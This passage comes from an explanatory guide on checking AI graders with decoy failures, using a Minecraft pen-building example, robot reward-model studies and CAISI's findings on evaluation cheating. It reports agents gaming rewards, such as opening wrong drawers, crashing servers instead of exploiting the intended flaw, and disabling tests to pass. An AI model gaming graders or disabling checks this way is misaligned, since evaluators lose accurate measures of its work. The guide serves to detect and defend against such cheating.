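To guard against this, the tester should divide the decoys by target defect before starting a repair. For example, the tester might use the empty pen and the pen without a gate to guide the repair, and keep the stolen cows and a gap in the fence hidden until the end. The hidden set should also include a few new recordings of empty pens, in other villages and with other kinds of fence. A grader that rejects the new empty pens but passes the stolen cows has only learned to check for animals.

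If a hidden decoy leads to another change in the grader, that decoy is no longer a test of the grader. The tester has to move it to the known set and make a replacement. Making one takes a few minutes in Minecraft, but a convincing fake spreadsheet may take hours, which limits how many rounds of repair are practical.

### Failures nobody thought to build

The main objection to decoys is that testers can only build the failures they can imagine. An agent that learns from a grader's verdicts tries many things and repeats whatever scores well, so it may find a weakness that no decoy tests for.

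Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* how the usual checks can miss such a weakness. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robots from camera images. Before training, Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance.

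Training with rewards from Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the rewards came from the simulator's record of the drawer, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6 points. On a physical robot, the untrained version opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, and the version trained on Robometer did so in 24.2%.

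This happened even though Robometer didn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. In most of its early failures, the robot made little progress and got a low score. Opening either drawer scored much higher, so the robot learned to open both. An agent whose early attempts end with no fence could learn to build empty pens for the same reason, even if the grader scored a pen with cows slightly higher.

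An unchanged grader's weaknesses can also matter more as an agent improves. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers improved a robot controller without using the AI judge's verdicts. Some failures were "hovers", in which the object hung over a tray instead of resting in it. The judge accepted 31.1% of hovers before the improvement and 50.0% of those that remained afterwards. The rate rose because a larger share of hovers were now below the tray's rim, where the judge was easiest to fool. Accepted hovers became rarer overall, but the old acceptance rate no longer described the judge's performance.

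The best reply to the objection is to look through agents' attempts for failures that testers didn't imagine. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before training began, so anyone who had watched a few dozen recordings would probably have seen it happen.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that can run before training. The tester sorts the untrained agent's attempts by type of failure and compares each type's average score with the average for the outcomes it could replace. Failures that score above that average are likely to become more common. On a second task, stacking blocks, this rule predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. The robot's rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it.

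They also repaired the grader by scoring each attempt again using images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its starting position. In these images, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening wrong drawers by only 1.9. A similar check could catch the decoy in which the player makes a waterfall but photographs a natural one. The tester would reopen the saved game, remove the natural waterfall and look at the final view again.

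### Reading transcripts

Most unexpected failures appear in the records of what agents did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that in at least 4.8% of the records from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the agent got credit for crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In at least 0.2% of the records from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the agent passed by disabling some of the checks. A tester can turn each of these into a decoy, such as a server crashed by an attack unrelated to the intended flaw.

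Someone who read only a few records would often miss the crashed servers and disabled checks. If they read 20 random CVE-Bench records, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no crashed servers. Even if they read 100 records, they would have an 82% chance of seeing no disabled checks.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) therefore recommends using AI models to review all the records and people to examine what the models flag. CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too much and narrowed their rules over time. For the pen, a first rule might be to flag every passing video in which the player never leads an animal. That would catch empty pens, along with some legitimate ones built around animals that were already there. A person could then separate the two.

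CAISI also found that reviewers did better when they had the intended solution and concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Using several models also helped, because the cases they disagreed on often pointed to an unclear rule. CAISI advises keeping the human labels to check later versions of the reviewer against them.

Reading transcripts only partly answers the objection. It can find a failure only after an agent has produced it, and if the agent is in training, the grader may already have rewarded that failure many times. An AI reviewer may also miss the same failures as the grader. People who check a random sample of passing outputs can find failures that no rule describes, but they will still miss rare ones.

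### When to retest

Developers should rerun the decoys after any change to the grader and review transcripts whenever the agent changes. CAISI warns that new models may find new ways to cheat. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that a system should nearly always pass and running it continually, so that a drop in the pass rate reveals a new fault. Decoys that a grader now rejects can serve the same purpose.

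Small changes in an instruction's wording can also change a grader's verdict. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.1 scored robot recordings on a scale of 1 to 5 under several paraphrases of the same instruction. When the paraphrases changed only the vocabulary, it rated 15.3% of the recordings as a failure under one version and a success under another. When the paraphrases described the goal from a different perspective, it did so for 30.0%.

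If a repair adds a requirement to the grader, the agent's instructions may need to include it. CAISI recommends telling agents all the rules that the evaluator will enforce and no others. Its own prompt for CVE-Bench was too strict because it barred agents from looking up additional information about a flaw, even though human researchers would normally inspect the program's source code. The new prompt allows this and states that crashing the server in some other way will count as a failure.

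### Whether to publish the decoys

Published decoys may end up in the training data for new models. A grader built on such a model might reject the empty pen because it has seen that exact example with the correct verdict, so the test would measure the grader's memory. An agent trained on the same data could also learn which shortcuts graders tend to miss.

Keeping decoys secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair. Open records have proved useful for SWE-bench, which publishes the records of agents on its leaderboard. When people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, they were able to use those records to work out how much this had affected the results.

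CAISI suggests compromises that suit decoys. Evaluators can publish a representative sample and hold back the rest, share sensitive material only on request, or make the material harder for automated programs to collect. CAISI also suggests scoring the agent with checks it doesn't know about, such as software tests that use different values from the ones it can see.

For the BASALT tasks, the tester could reasonably publish the requirements, the method and one or two decoys per task, and keep the other recordings private. Agents should be told that stealing cows is against the rules, but they don't need to see the videos used to test whether a grader notices the theft. The tester should also replace the private recordings from time to time, because the company that runs an AI grader may receive a copy of everything submitted to it.

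### What an evaluation report should disclose

CAISI encourages evaluators who can't share their records to describe at least how they ran the evaluation and how they reviewed the results. For an evaluation that relies on a grader, the report should include:

- the full grader configuration, the date of the test and any later changes
- how the tester made the decoys, confirmed that they fail and checked that the defects are visible
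- the number of decoys accepted for each target defect, and the number of positive controls accepted, with the bounds on both rates
- every repair, with both acceptance rates before and after it, and which decoys guided it
- how many transcripts people and AI reviewers examined, how they chose them and what they found
- which decoys remain private, and how an outside researcher can request them

A made-up entry for a pen grader might read: "The first version passed 4 of 6 known decoys and 19 of 20 successes. We added a separate question for each requirement. The new version passed none of the known decoys, 1 of 6 unseen ones and 17 of 20 successes. The unseen decoy it passed was the pen with stolen cows, so the grader's verdicts should not be used to rule out harm to the village."
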